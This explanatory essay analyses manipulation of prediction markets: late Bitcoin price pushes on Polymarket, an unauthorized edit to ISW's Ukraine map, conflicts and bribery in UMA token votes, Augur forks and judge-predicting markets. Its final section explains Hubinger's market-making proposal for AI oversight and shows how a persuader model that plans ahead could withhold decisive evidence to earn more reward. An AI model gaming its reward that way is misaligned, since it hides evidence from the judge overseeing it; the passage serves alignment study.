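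If the purchase raises her chance of winning from 41% to 65%, her shares gain $2,112 in expected value (8,800 × $0.24), so the purchase is worth making. The holdings, the size of the purchase and the two win rates are close to averages that Dai and colleagues report. The price rise and the fees are invented, because the study doesn't link trades on Binance to wallets on Polymarket.

### The last ten seconds

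If traders were making such pushes, trading at the end of each round should differ from trading earlier in the round. Dai and colleagues divided the rounds into ten-second intervals and measured the imbalance between aggressive buying and selling on Binance. Before Polymarket offered these contracts, the last interval looked much like the others. After the launch, the typical imbalance in the last interval was 50% higher than in the rest of the round, and price movements were 15% larger.

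A push could matter most in the roughly 6% of rounds that were still close to even ten seconds before the end, with the "up" share between 40 and 60 cents. The extra imbalance in those rounds was about 3.9 times that in other rounds.

In near-even rounds, about a quarter of the price movement in the last ten seconds also reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other rounds and no detectable reversal before the launch. A price change caused by news about Bitcoin should last longer.

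Dai and colleagues identified the rounds with the largest pushes by dividing the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same round. They labelled as manipulated the top tenth, 1,613 rounds in which this ratio was at least 16. The final imbalance in these rounds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in a typical earlier interval. Many of these rounds took place at night or on weekends, when fewer people trade and the same purchase moves the price further.

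The side that the push favoured won surprisingly often, even when the market had almost written it off:

| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in normal rounds | Underdog wins after a large push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

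These figures show that large late trades change results, but not why people made them, since any big purchase raises the price whatever the buyer's intent. Better evidence of intent is that the pattern began when the contract was introduced and was strongest where the bet was still undecided.

Hedging is the main innocent explanation, but it fits the trades poorly. A dealer who has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, so he might buy Bitcoin as protection. But the dealers in these rounds were short only about 1,350 shares on average before an upward push, so they could lose at most about $1,400. Covering that loss would not require $1.7 million of Bitcoin. A dealer would also normally buy as his exposure built up, but nearly all the buying came at the very end.

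### Who gained and who paid

Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in manipulated rounds and almost nothing in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and dealers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated rounds. With looser or stricter definitions, the manipulators' gain ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million.

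The definition selects wallets for their profits, so the group was bound to have made money. Some members may have been lucky, and others may have learned to expect pushes without making any, so 821 is not a count of proven manipulators. But the group did not profit in normal rounds, which suggests that its gains came from more than general trading skill.

The $8.2 million also covers only the bets, before fees and any losses on Bitcoin. It averages $5,096 per manipulated round, so a loss of about 0.3% from buying and selling back $1.7 million of Bitcoin each round would erase it. The median price change over a whole five-minute round was less than 0.07%, so the pushers probably kept much of the money.

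In the researchers' theoretical model, ordinary holders of "up" shares also win less often than they should. After someone buys an "up" share, a dealer who sees a late purchase of Bitcoin can't tell whether the buyer has news or is trying to win a bet, so he raises his price by less than he otherwise would. The closing price is then less likely to end above the starting price. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing the price up, but an ordinary holder can't. Because the dealer raises his price by less, the closing price also carries less information about Bitcoin.

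### Longer rounds and averaged prices

In a longer round, the price has more time to move away from its starting level, so a push of a given size decides fewer bets. In the simplest version of the model, each Bitcoin order comes from an informed trader with probability π and is otherwise random. If the number of orders before the final seconds is even, a push can decide the result only when buys equal sells. With π at 0.4, the chance of a tie is 42% after two orders, 10% after ten and 3% after twenty.

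Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled on the same kind of single reading and had been trading for four months when the five-minute contract launched. At its settlement times, the imbalance in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and no reversal followed.

The other remedy is to settle bets on an average price. If our trader lifts the price by 0.06% for ten seconds, a sixty-second average rises by only 0.01%. To lift the average by 0.06%, she could buy six times as much Bitcoin in the last ten seconds. If the price rises in proportion, it goes up by 0.36%, and she loses 0.18% on a purchase of $10.2 million. With fees, that costs about $22,400, and her shares can pay at most $8,800. Holding the price up for the whole minute would be cheaper. If that takes a purchase of about the original size every ten seconds, it costs roughly 6 × $1,190 = $7,140, which is more than three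 times her expected gain.

Polymarket adopted this remedy after Bloomberg reported the study's first version in July 2026. On 7 August it began settling the five-minute contract on a thirty-second average, and a week later it moved to sixty seconds, with the starting price averaged in the same way. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the sixty-second rule. The extra trading in near-even rounds and the reversals both disappeared. Before the change, an underdog priced at ten cents or less won 27% of the time after a large push in its favour. Under the sixty-second rule it won 2.5% of the time after such a push, compared with 2.0% in normal rounds.

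The 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator before the change had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. Under the new rule they made $8,000. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, since wallets chosen for past profits include some that were lucky and unlikely to stay so. This selection doesn't affect the change in win rates, because the researchers chose those rounds by the size of the push, not by who profited.

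Averaging doesn't remove the incentive when the bet is large enough. With 88,000 shares instead of 8,800, the same rise in the chance of winning would be worth $21,120, and holding the price up for a minute would be profitable again. She would have trouble buying that many shares when only about 105,000 change hands in a typical round. A limit on holdings, which Dai and colleagues also suggest, would prevent her from doing so.

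### An edited map of Ukraine

By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 open bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). One was on whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in the city of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Its resolution source was the interactive map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington.

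Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* reproduces the rules. The intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on November 15, even if Russia later lost control of it.

Someone shaded part of ISW's map of the front line in Ukraine red. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance, which vanished after the bet resolved. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) likewise reported that the edit let the bet resolve for those who had backed a Russian capture. ISW (2025) confirmed the "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on 17 November and apologized for it. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, ISW also removed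 the employee involved.

The false edit is well established, but the editor's motive remains unproven. The timing suggests a bet, but it can't show that the editor held shares or took money from someone who did. Accounts of the timing also conflict. 404 Media reported that the advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, while ISW dated the edit to the following night, when the bet's deadline fell.

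The possible winnings were large enough to tempt someone. Responsible Statecraft gives a potential profit of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents a share. At that price, $30 would buy roughly 10,000 shares, which would pay $10,000. A person with access to the map could make the edit with almost no money or effort, though they would risk losing their job.

Under the rules, a brief edit to the map was enough to settle the bet, just as a brief push on the price was enough when Polymarket used a single price reading. ISW removed the shading before its staff began their normal work on 16 November. A rule that required the intersection to stay red for two days would have prevented the edit from settling the bet, but it would also have delayed payment to the winners of honest bets by two days.

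### Thermometers and reporters

The choice of measurement matters in the same way for instruments. Suppose a bet pays if a weather station records 25°C or more today. The true high is 23°C, but someone warms the sensor by three degrees for five minutes in mid-afternoon. The recorded high becomes 26°C, and the bet wins. This would raise the day's average temperature by about a hundredth of a degree. If the rules used the middle reading of three stations, the bettor would have to tamper with two of them.

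Neither remedy is available when the source is one person's account. Suppose the market in Harbour Bank settles on a local reporter's article about whether the bank closed on Friday, and she writes that it did. Traders who stand to lose $50,000 could threaten her, complain to her editor or offer her money to change a sentence. She would face this pressure even though she has no stake in the bet.

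Delaying settlement can protect a bet from a false map, but it can also increase the pressure on a reporter, because it gives traders more time to demand changes to her article. The market could instead settle on the article's first version and ignore later changes. Traders would then have no reason to demand a correction, but an honest mistake would be final. Requiring two independent articles seems safer, if two reporters cover the story.

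### "Not readily susceptible to manipulation"

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, exchanges designated as contract markets by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that CFTC staff reaffirmed this requirement for event contracts in Staff Advisory 26-08, issued in 2026. An advisory gives the staff's interpretation of existing law and is not a new regulation.

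The test sets no numerical threshold, and the word "readily" matters because almost any price will move if someone spends enough. Dai and colleagues argue that bets on asset prices raise exactly the concern behind the test, but their results suggest that whether a contract is readily manipulated depends more on how it settles than on its subject. The five-minute Bitcoin bet was easy to manipulate when it settled on one price reading and apparently much harder when it settled on a sixty-second average.

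Well before these contracts existed, the regulator's economists Onur and Reiffen examined whether a 2012 change in the Chicago Board of Trade's closing-price procedure had made its prices harder to manipulate (*The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, 2018).

Some newer products avoid relying on a single moment. Hourly event contracts from the exchange operator CME Group settle on an average price over the last thirty or sixty seconds. CME certified to the CFTC in November 2025 that these contracts meet the legal requirements. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees options on stock indexes, approved Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100. These run for at least a week and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines the orders of many traders.

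Kalshi, by contrast, listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. The Bitcoin study found little sign of manipulation at fifteen minutes, but that result may not apply to metals, because the cost of moving a metal's price depends on how heavily it is trading when the contract settles.

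## Polymarket disputes settled by token holders who may also bet

A price feed or a map leaves a judge little to interpret, but many bets depend on the meaning of words such as "ceasefire" or "permanent". When traders on Polymarket disagree about such a bet, the verdict usually comes from a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token issued by a service of the same name. These voters may own shares in the bet they are deciding.

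### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose a contract pays $1 a share if Harbour Bank closes by Friday, and a computer fault shuts its doors for an hour on Thursday. Polymarket describes this procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome, such as "yes", and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the "yes" shares pay out.
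3. A challenge opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new challenge window. If nobody challenges the second proposal, it decides the bet.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the token holders, who debate it for a day or two on the chat platform Discord.
5. The token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A dispute that goes to a vote of token holders takes four to six days. The proposer and the challenger each post a $750 bond, and whoever is wrong loses it. If the proposer loses, half of that bond goes to the challenger, according to UMA's *FAQs*. Someone with no shares therefore needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning to expect a profit from a challenge. A trader with 10,000 shares that are about to become worthless needs a chance of only about 7%.

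Voters must first stake their tokens, which locks the tokens up for at least a week. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Voters submit their answers in scrambled form on the first day and reveal them on the second, so nobody can copy a vote before the first day ends.

An answer wins if voters cast at least 5 million tokens and the holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question moves to the next round, and voters can eventually delete it. UMA raised the agreement threshold from a simple majority to 65%, which makes it harder to force through a false answer but lets anyone with slightly more than 35% of the stake block a true one.

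### What the penalty rewards

Under the voting penalty described in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a voter loses 0.1% of her stake each time she misses a vote or votes for a losing answer. The lost tokens go to the voters who chose the winning answer, in proportion to their stakes.

Suppose people have staked 20 million tokens, an illustrative figure, worth $0.40 each, roughly the price in CoinMarketCap's *Latest UMA (UMA) News Update*. Holders of 16 million tokens vote "no", and the other 4 million tokens are on the losing side. A voter with 10,000 tokens loses ten tokens ($4) if she is on the losing side and gains 2.5 tokens ($1) if she is on the winning side.

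Small penalties add up when votes are frequent. Barron's (2026) counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket contracts in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Missing or losing all of them would have cost a voter about 30% of her stake in one month.

None of these payments depends on whether Harbour Bank closed. A voter who thinks the answer is "no" still does best by voting "yes" if she expects "yes" to win. If everyone expects the same verdict, they all vote for it and it wins, whether it is "yes" or "no". Similarly, the market on the sentence that was true when its price was high could settle at either of two prices.

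UMA's answer relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who must meet in New York without talking beforehand might both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. UMA argues that people voting in secret will similarly settle on the truth, because well-informed strangers can all find it on their own.

This is convincing for the winner of a football match. *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a post by Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller, argues that it is much less convincing for disputes, because they tend to arise where no answer is obvious. Voters may then converge on a shared prejudice or misreading, and the result can be stable and wrong. The post also compares UMA voters with arbitrators, who, unlike the voters, have to give reasons for their decision and try to persuade one another.

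Voters looking for a common answer can also use the market price. UMA's *Voter Guide* warns them not to vote based on the odds, but suggests doing extra research before voting against strong ones. Prices, in turn, depend on how traders expect the vote to go. On 29 March, the odds that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken rose as high as 96.5% without any new reports of a conversation. Barron's attributed the rise to a voter with about 10% of the vote, who had announced on Discord that he was voting "yes". If other voters then took the high price as evidence, his announcement would have influenced them both directly and through the price.

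### Shares against tokens

A voter who owns shares has to weigh them against the penalty. Suppose our voter with 10,000 tokens also holds 1,000 "yes" shares, and she thinks "no" has an 80% chance of winning. Ignoring the small reward for voting with the winning side, her expected penalty is $0.80 if she votes "no" and $3.20 if she votes "yes". Voting "yes" costs her an extra $2.40 on average, which is worth it if her vote raises the chance of a "yes" verdict by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

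Her tokens are only 0.05% of the total, so her vote may not have even that much effect. But a voter with a million tokens has 5% of the total and would pay only $240 for the same choice. If he holds 10,000 "yes" shares, a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of winning would offset the $240 on average.

UMA accepts that the penalty is small and says the real protection is the token's value. It argues that if voters corrupted a verdict, the token's price would collapse before they could withdraw their stakes and sell, so an attack would cost far more than it could earn.

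Whether it would depends on the numbers. An attacker could buy 13 million of the 20 million staked tokens from their owners, for $5.2 million at $0.40 each. If the owners refuse to sell, he has to buy and stake new tokens, which increases the total. He then needs about 37.1 million tokens, for $14.9 million. Purchases this large would push up the price, so both figures are too low. (UMA's FAQs also say that an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, but its voting rules count only staked ones.)

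But the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards, so he loses only the fall in their value. If the price halves, he loses $7.4 million on the 37.1 million tokens. He could recover this by buying about 7.8 million shares at 5 cents and having them ruled worth $1, if enough people will sell them.

Few contracts are that large, though some may be. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. The $345 million is probably trading volume, which counts a share every time it changes hands, so the amount that depended on the verdict would have been smaller. An attacker could also vote with the same tokens in several disputes at once, and would bear the loss from a collapse in the token's price only once.

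He may not need to own 65% either. Dina reported that nine holders controlled half the voting power, so a few of them could be enough if they agreed to vote together and some other voters followed the expected majority. Each would bear only the loss on his own tokens, and the honest holders would bear the rest.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker who can't afford the tokens might pay their owners to vote his way. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described how such a bribe could work without being paid. He called this the P + epsilon attack, where P is what a voter earns for siding with the majority and epsilon is a small extra amount.

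Suppose Harbour Bank did not close, but the briber wants a "yes". He promises every voter with 10,000 tokens $7 if she votes "yes" and "no" wins. If "yes" wins, he pays nothing. With the winning side again holding 80% of the tokens, her results are:

| Her vote | "No" wins | "Yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | +$1 | −$4 |
| "Yes" without the promise | −$4 | +$1 |
| "Yes" with the promise | +$3 | +$1 |

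With the promise, voting "yes" is better in both columns. If all voters follow this reasoning, "yes" wins and the briber owes them nothing.

A failed attempt would also cost the briber little, no more than $4,900. At most 35% of the staked tokens can be on the losing side of a verdict, which is 7 million tokens in this example, and he would owe $7 for every 10,000 of them. He can get around the secrecy of the vote by paying after everyone reveals their votes on the second day.

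The table leaves out the value of the tokens. This hardly matters for a voter who holds $4,000 of them and has almost no influence on the result. But a voter with 2 million tokens, worth $800,000, loses $400,000 if a false verdict halves the price. The equivalent promise to him is only $1,400, so he has good reason to refuse it if his vote could decide the result. Concentrated voting power makes this cheap bribe less effective, but it also means a richer attacker has fewer people to persuade.

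Voters must also believe that the briber will pay. He could deposit the money in a blockchain program that pays automatically, but someone who wants a true verdict could use the same kind of program to make a competing promise.

### Who votes

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal examined the voters using a year of Polymarket and blockchain records. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

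Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. A spokeswoman said the system spreads authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to a single decision maker. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" in March and promised improvements. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, which oversees UMA, said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money.

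Some voters defend betting on the disputes they help decide. UMA.rocks, which pools tokens and has a committee vote on behalf of their owners, cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. In late April it dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of past market manipulation. He denied the allegations but told the newspaper that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on how to resolve them. He thinks voters without a stake spend at most five minutes on research, while those with money at risk look for the best resolution.

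A voter who can bet on a disputed market has a reason to study the dispute before buying shares. But once she owns them, she profits if the vote favors her side, whether or not she still thinks that side is right.

The figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not that they have changed verdicts. The 60% is a share of voters, not of tokens, and a voter with a Polymarket account may not have bet on the contract in dispute. In the 300 disputes, a voter may have bet only a few dollars, and may even have voted against his own bet. The true number of conflicts could also be higher, because a person can vote from one wallet and bet from another that nobody has linked to it. Wallets are also a poor guide to how concentrated token ownership is, because one person may own several wallets and a pool may hold tokens for many people.

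Polymarket's 0.2% is the share of contracts that go to a vote, and those few votes can still decide large bets. The figure leaves out false proposals that drew fewer than two challenges. The share is also higher among contracts that can go to UMA if the total includes ones that never do, such as the five-minute Bitcoin bets, which start 288 times a day.

One way to test whether voters' stakes affect the result would be to remove every voter with a stake and recount. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader from British Columbia, lost $567 after 87% of the votes supported the view that a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon covered Hezbollah. Bringing that majority below 65% would require discarding about 63% of all votes cast, all from the winning side. But this test would miss voters who had no stake and followed those who did.

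### The Ukraine minerals deal

The best-known allegation of manipulation concerns a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The contract resolved "yes" in late March. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) states that a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle this $7 million contract in a questionable way.

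The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket told users that the verdict went against its clarification of the rules, but refused to refund the losers. A voter could still have defended "Yes" by arguing that agreeing to a deal does not require signing it. Officials had reported an agreement on terms in late February, before a planned signing collapsed after a public argument at the White House.

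Whether this was manipulation depends on whether the large voter held "yes" shares and whether he voted against his own reading of the rules, and his 25% share of the vote shows neither. He also could not have won alone. If everyone votes, someone with 25% needs a third of the remaining votes for a simple majority and about 53% of them to reach 65%. But other voters who expected his side to win had a reason to join it, whatever they thought of the deal.

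### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

A dispute over a company's Bitcoin sale shows how much trouble a contract's wording can cause, even without misconduct. Traders bet on whether MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company held more than 840,000 bitcoins and had last sold some in 2022. Its executive chairman, Michael Saylor, had said it would probably sell some to pay a dividend.

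Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. It disclosed the sale on 1 June, a day after the contract's deadline. The filing covered sales up to 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, nearly eight hours before the deadline, so the sale took place in time.

Polymarket ruled that it did not count, stating in a clarification that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor a consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the contract's period. Two traders challenged proposals to resolve the market as "no", which sent the dispute to UMA's voters, and the price of "yes" shares fell below 1 cent.

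Polymarket's reading has a practical advantage. If evidence could arrive at any time, a company might disclose a sale months later, so nobody could safely pay the holders of "no" shares in June. But the market's title referred to selling Bitcoin, not to announcing a sale. *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026) reported that Polymarket added the clarification after the conflict had begun. Several traders complained that it had changed the rules when most of the trading was already over. A better contract would have set separate deadlines for the sale and its disclosure, such as 31 May and 7 June.

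A voter could honestly choose either reading, so a vote for "yes" or "no" would be poor evidence of manipulation. Ambiguous wording makes manipulation easier to hide, because a voter who holds shares can choose whichever defensible reading pays her.

The clarification also affects what voters expect of each other. Polymarket's rules forbid clarifications that change the fundamental intent of a question, and UMA's voters should consider clarifications but still decide the result themselves. UMA's *What Are Prediction Market Clarifications* argues that clarifications reduce ambiguity and make the voting incentives work better. A note from Polymarket in favour of "no" does make it easier for voters to agree, because each of them can infer from it what the others are likely to choose, but a mistaken note could have the same effect. Voters don't always follow such notes, as the minerals verdict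 shows.

### Changes to the system

Polymarket made its most important change to proposals in September 2025, before the Strategy dispute, when it began restricting them in some markets to accounts that UMA approves based on past accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. Disputes later rose again as trading grew. By the time of the Wall Street Journal's analysis, there had already been over 1,150 in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

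In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin audited a new program that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket's contracts. *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) reports no critical or high-severity faults and eight medium ones, all of which UMA resolved. The program keeps the two rounds of proposals. It gives UMA's staff and software control over opening questions, and only an approved account can record the final result. OpenZeppelin assumed that these operators are honest and that the token vote is sound, so the audit covered the code around the vote but not the voters' incentives.

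The vote itself appears unchanged in these respects. UMA still describes a 65% threshold and a 0.1% penalty, and mentions no ban on voting by people who hold shares.

UMA now resolves a smaller share of Polymarket's trading, however. On Polymarket US, a separate American exchange, an in-house team resolves the contracts, according to Polymarket's *What is an Oracle?*. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) reported that this exchange overtook the international platform in the third quarter of 2026, with $17.3 billion of trading against $17.1 billion. Using an in-house team avoids the token vote but requires traders to trust the company's staff.

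### Augur's rule for splitting in two

Augur, a prediction market launched in 2018, also has its token holders rule on disputed outcomes, but it uses a different threat to keep them honest. Each new challenge requires a larger bond. If a bond reaches 2.5% of all the tokens, Augur forks, splitting into a separate copy for each possible answer.

In one copy, Harbour Bank closed by Friday, and in the other it did not. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one copy, and they can't move them back. The copy that receives the most tokens determines how the disputed bet pays.

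Suppose all the tokens together are worth $10 million, and attackers with $6 million of them choose the false copy and win the disputed bet. If traders refuse to use a market with a false record, the attackers' tokens become worthless, while the honest holders still have theirs in the true copy. The attack is therefore profitable only if the attackers stand to win more than $6 million. By contrast, a false UMA verdict lowers the value of every voter's tokens, including those of honest voters.

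Augur's protection works only if its tokens are worth enough compared with the bets, including bets elsewhere that depend on its verdict. Traders must also agree afterwards on which copy is true and care enough to use it. They probably would if someone had invented a bank failure. After Strategy's sale, though, traders might have split between the copy in which the sale counted and the one in which it did not. Both sets of tokens could then have kept some value, making the threat much weaker.

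### Markets that pay without a verdict

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other instead of holding a vote. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions whose answers nobody can check. Forecasters report in turn, and after each report the market ends with a fixed probability. All but a few are paid based on the final forecast.

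If a forecaster reports p and the final forecast is r, her score is

r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p).

This is the logarithmic score with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance that Harbour Bank secretly broke its lending rules. Later forecasters will see her report and add their own information. Their forecasts may be higher or lower than 30%, but if she expected them to be higher on average, she should already have raised her own, so she expects r to average 30%. Her expected score is −0.61 if she reports 30%, −0.64 if she reports 20% and −0.69 if she reports 50%.

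The argument holds only if later forecasters bring a good deal of new information. If the last one copied the scored forecaster, r would equal p, and the scored forecaster would earn the most by reporting 0% or 100%. This is the same incentive to make the result more predictable, except that the result here is another person's forecast. The last few forecasters therefore need a different payment, since too little new information arrives after them.

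Forecasters must also interpret each other's reports correctly and expect later forecasters to be honest. If everyone expects the final forecast to be 90% regardless of the evidence, reporting 90% earns the most, and the market has the same problem as a UMA vote. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in the design of Srinivasan and colleagues, but not necessarily the only one.

The scores also have to outweigh anything else the forecasters could gain. If Polymarket used the final forecast to settle a contract, a forecaster with 10,000 "yes" shares could gain $1,000 by raising the final forecast enough to make a "yes" ruling ten percentage points more likely. A score of a few dollars would not deter her from doing so.

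## A human judge whose verdict the market predicts

A self-resolving market scores forecasters against each other when nobody can check the answer. Another option is to name one trusted person and pay traders for predicting what she will conclude after studying the case.

A human judge rarely has time to study every case. Suppose a regulator wants an experienced examiner to rate how well each of 200 small banks manages its risks, on a scale from 0 to 100. A careful review takes her 80 hours, so reviewing all the banks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Instead, the regulator opens a market on each rating, lets people trade for a month and then picks ten banks at random. The examiner reviews those ten in 800 hours, and her ratings settle their markets. The regulator refunds the traders in the other 190 markets and uses the final prices there as estimates of the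 ratings she would have given.

This arrangement is called prediction-augmented evaluation. It also works if the predictions come from a program trained on the examiner's few reviews.

The draw has to come after trading, because otherwise traders would study only the ten banks that count. But waiting weakens the reward for research. Research that would earn a trader $40 on a bank the examiner reviews earns her only $2 on average if the examiner reviews one bank in twenty. The regulator can compensate by multiplying the stakes by twenty, just as a decision maker who chooses at random divides each score by the probability of the action he took.

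The prices estimate the examiner's opinion, including her mistakes. If she overrates banks with well-written reports, traders who predict her accurately will overrate them too.

### Five films

Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) describes a small test of this idea with real money. The judge was Clément Lesaege, chief technology officer of Kleros, which runs a blockchain-based arbitration service. In March 2026, 113 people began trading on how he would rate 16 films if he watched them. The ratings were percentiles, so a score of 76 means he ranked the film above about 76% of those he had rated.

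An "up" share paid one cent per percentile point. Someone who bought ten shares in *Demolition Man* at 55 cents received 76 cents for each and made $2.10.

Lesaege watched five of the films. Three had the highest market estimates, one came from a random draw, and he chose the last himself. Kleros compared the market with Criticker, the site where he records his ratings, and with predictions that he made using a ChatGPT account that had his rating history in its memory:

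| Film | Why he watched it | His rating | Market | Criticker | Lesaege with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Top three | 27 | 71 | 79 | 30 |
| *Alien* | Top three | 23 | 70 | 86 | 55 |
| *Bacurau* | Top three | 30 | 67 | 62 | 55 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 37 | 54 | 24 | 57 |
| *Demolition Man* | His choice | 76 | 61 | 46 | 61 |
| Average error | | | 32 | 38 | 19 |

Five films are too few to show that traders knew something about Lesaege's taste, although Kleros regards the market's lead over Criticker as a real sign that they did. Criticker was closer on two of the five. Predicting 50 for every film would have given an average error of about 22. By Kleros' own measure, the market's ranking of the films was also off by an average of 2.4 places, the maximum possible for five films. A random order would be off by 1.6 on average.

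The way Kleros chose the films may make the market look less accurate than it was. Three of the five were the films with the highest estimates, which are likely to include those that traders overestimated most. Kleros gives another explanation: Lesaege is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so a new film has to compete with a list of favourites. The randomly chosen film avoids the selection problem, but it is only one film, with an error of 17.

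Lesaege also posted the three highest estimates online before he watched those films, so the prices could have influenced his ratings. They didn't pull his ratings up to the market's level, since he gave all three films 30 or less. But they could have lowered his ratings, because a judge may mark down a film that seems overpraised. Hiding the prices from the judge would prevent this influence.

### Paying for arguments

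Traders who have bet on a person's verdict have a reason to try to persuade her. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to use this influence instead of preventing it.

He starts with a trader who can change the probability of an event. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents, a "no" share costs 60 cents, and the trader has $100. If he can raise the chance to 70%, he buys 250 "yes" shares and expects a profit of $75. If he can lower it to 10%, he buys about 167 "no" shares and expects a profit of $50. In either direction, he earns more by moving the chance further from the price. So when the price stops moving, probably no available action would still make such a profit. That price is roughly the chance of the event after every possible manipulation.

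Suppose the market predicts whether a certain person believes a claim. Traders can then manipulate the outcome by giving her arguments, and a stable price estimates what she would believe after hearing all of them.

The proposal trains two AI models, which we can call the predictor and the persuader. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor states a probability pₜ, its forecast of how likely the judge will finally think the answer is "yes".
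2. The persuader writes an argument meant to move the next prediction as far as possible from pₜ. It can question the predictor while choosing what to write.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction, pₜ₊₁.
4. The steps repeat until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out. The judge then reads all the arguments and states her own probability, h.

The persuader's reward in round t is the size of the change,

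|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

and its loss is the same number with a minus sign. The predictor's loss should be smallest when pₜ equals h. The logarithmic score gives one suitable loss:

−[h ln pₜ + (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)].

After training, the developers discard the persuader and keep the predictor. Users can then ask it questions without sitting through the arguments.

Suppose the judge is a retired auditor, and the claim is that Harbour Bank can repay all its depositors. A run of three rounds might go as follows:

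| Round | Prediction | Argument | Next prediction | Persuader's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | The largest borrower has stopped paying | 25% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 25% | An insurer covers that loan | 80% | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 80% | The policy excludes the first tenth of the loss | 75% | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The auditor reads all three arguments and settles on 75%. A prediction of 75% then has the lowest possible loss, 0.56. With enough training on such questions, the predictor learns to give 75% from the start, because it can anticipate both the bad news about the loan and the reply. Further arguments then hardly change its prediction, and the persuader earns almost nothing.

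The method can also handle open questions. The predictor then gives a probability to every answer the judge might write, and users can draw sample answers from the predictor's distribution.

Hubinger compares this with debate, another proposal for supervising AI systems, in which two models defend competing answers and a person picks the winner. A debate covers the two answers the debaters find easiest to defend, whereas the persuader can argue for any answer that would change the prediction. He therefore tentatively thinks the result should be closer to what the judge would believe after considering everything.

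### Why neither model may plan ahead

The design works only if both models are myopic, meaning that each tries to do well in the current round and ignores later ones.

Suppose the prediction is 60%. The persuader has an audit report that would lower it to 20% and end the discussion, and a weak reassurance that would raise it to 80%. A myopic persuader shows the report at once, because the report earns 0.40 and the reassurance only 0.20. A persuader that plans ahead offers the reassurance first and earns 0.20, then shows the report and earns another 0.60. If the rounds run out before it shows the report, the auditor never sees the most important evidence.

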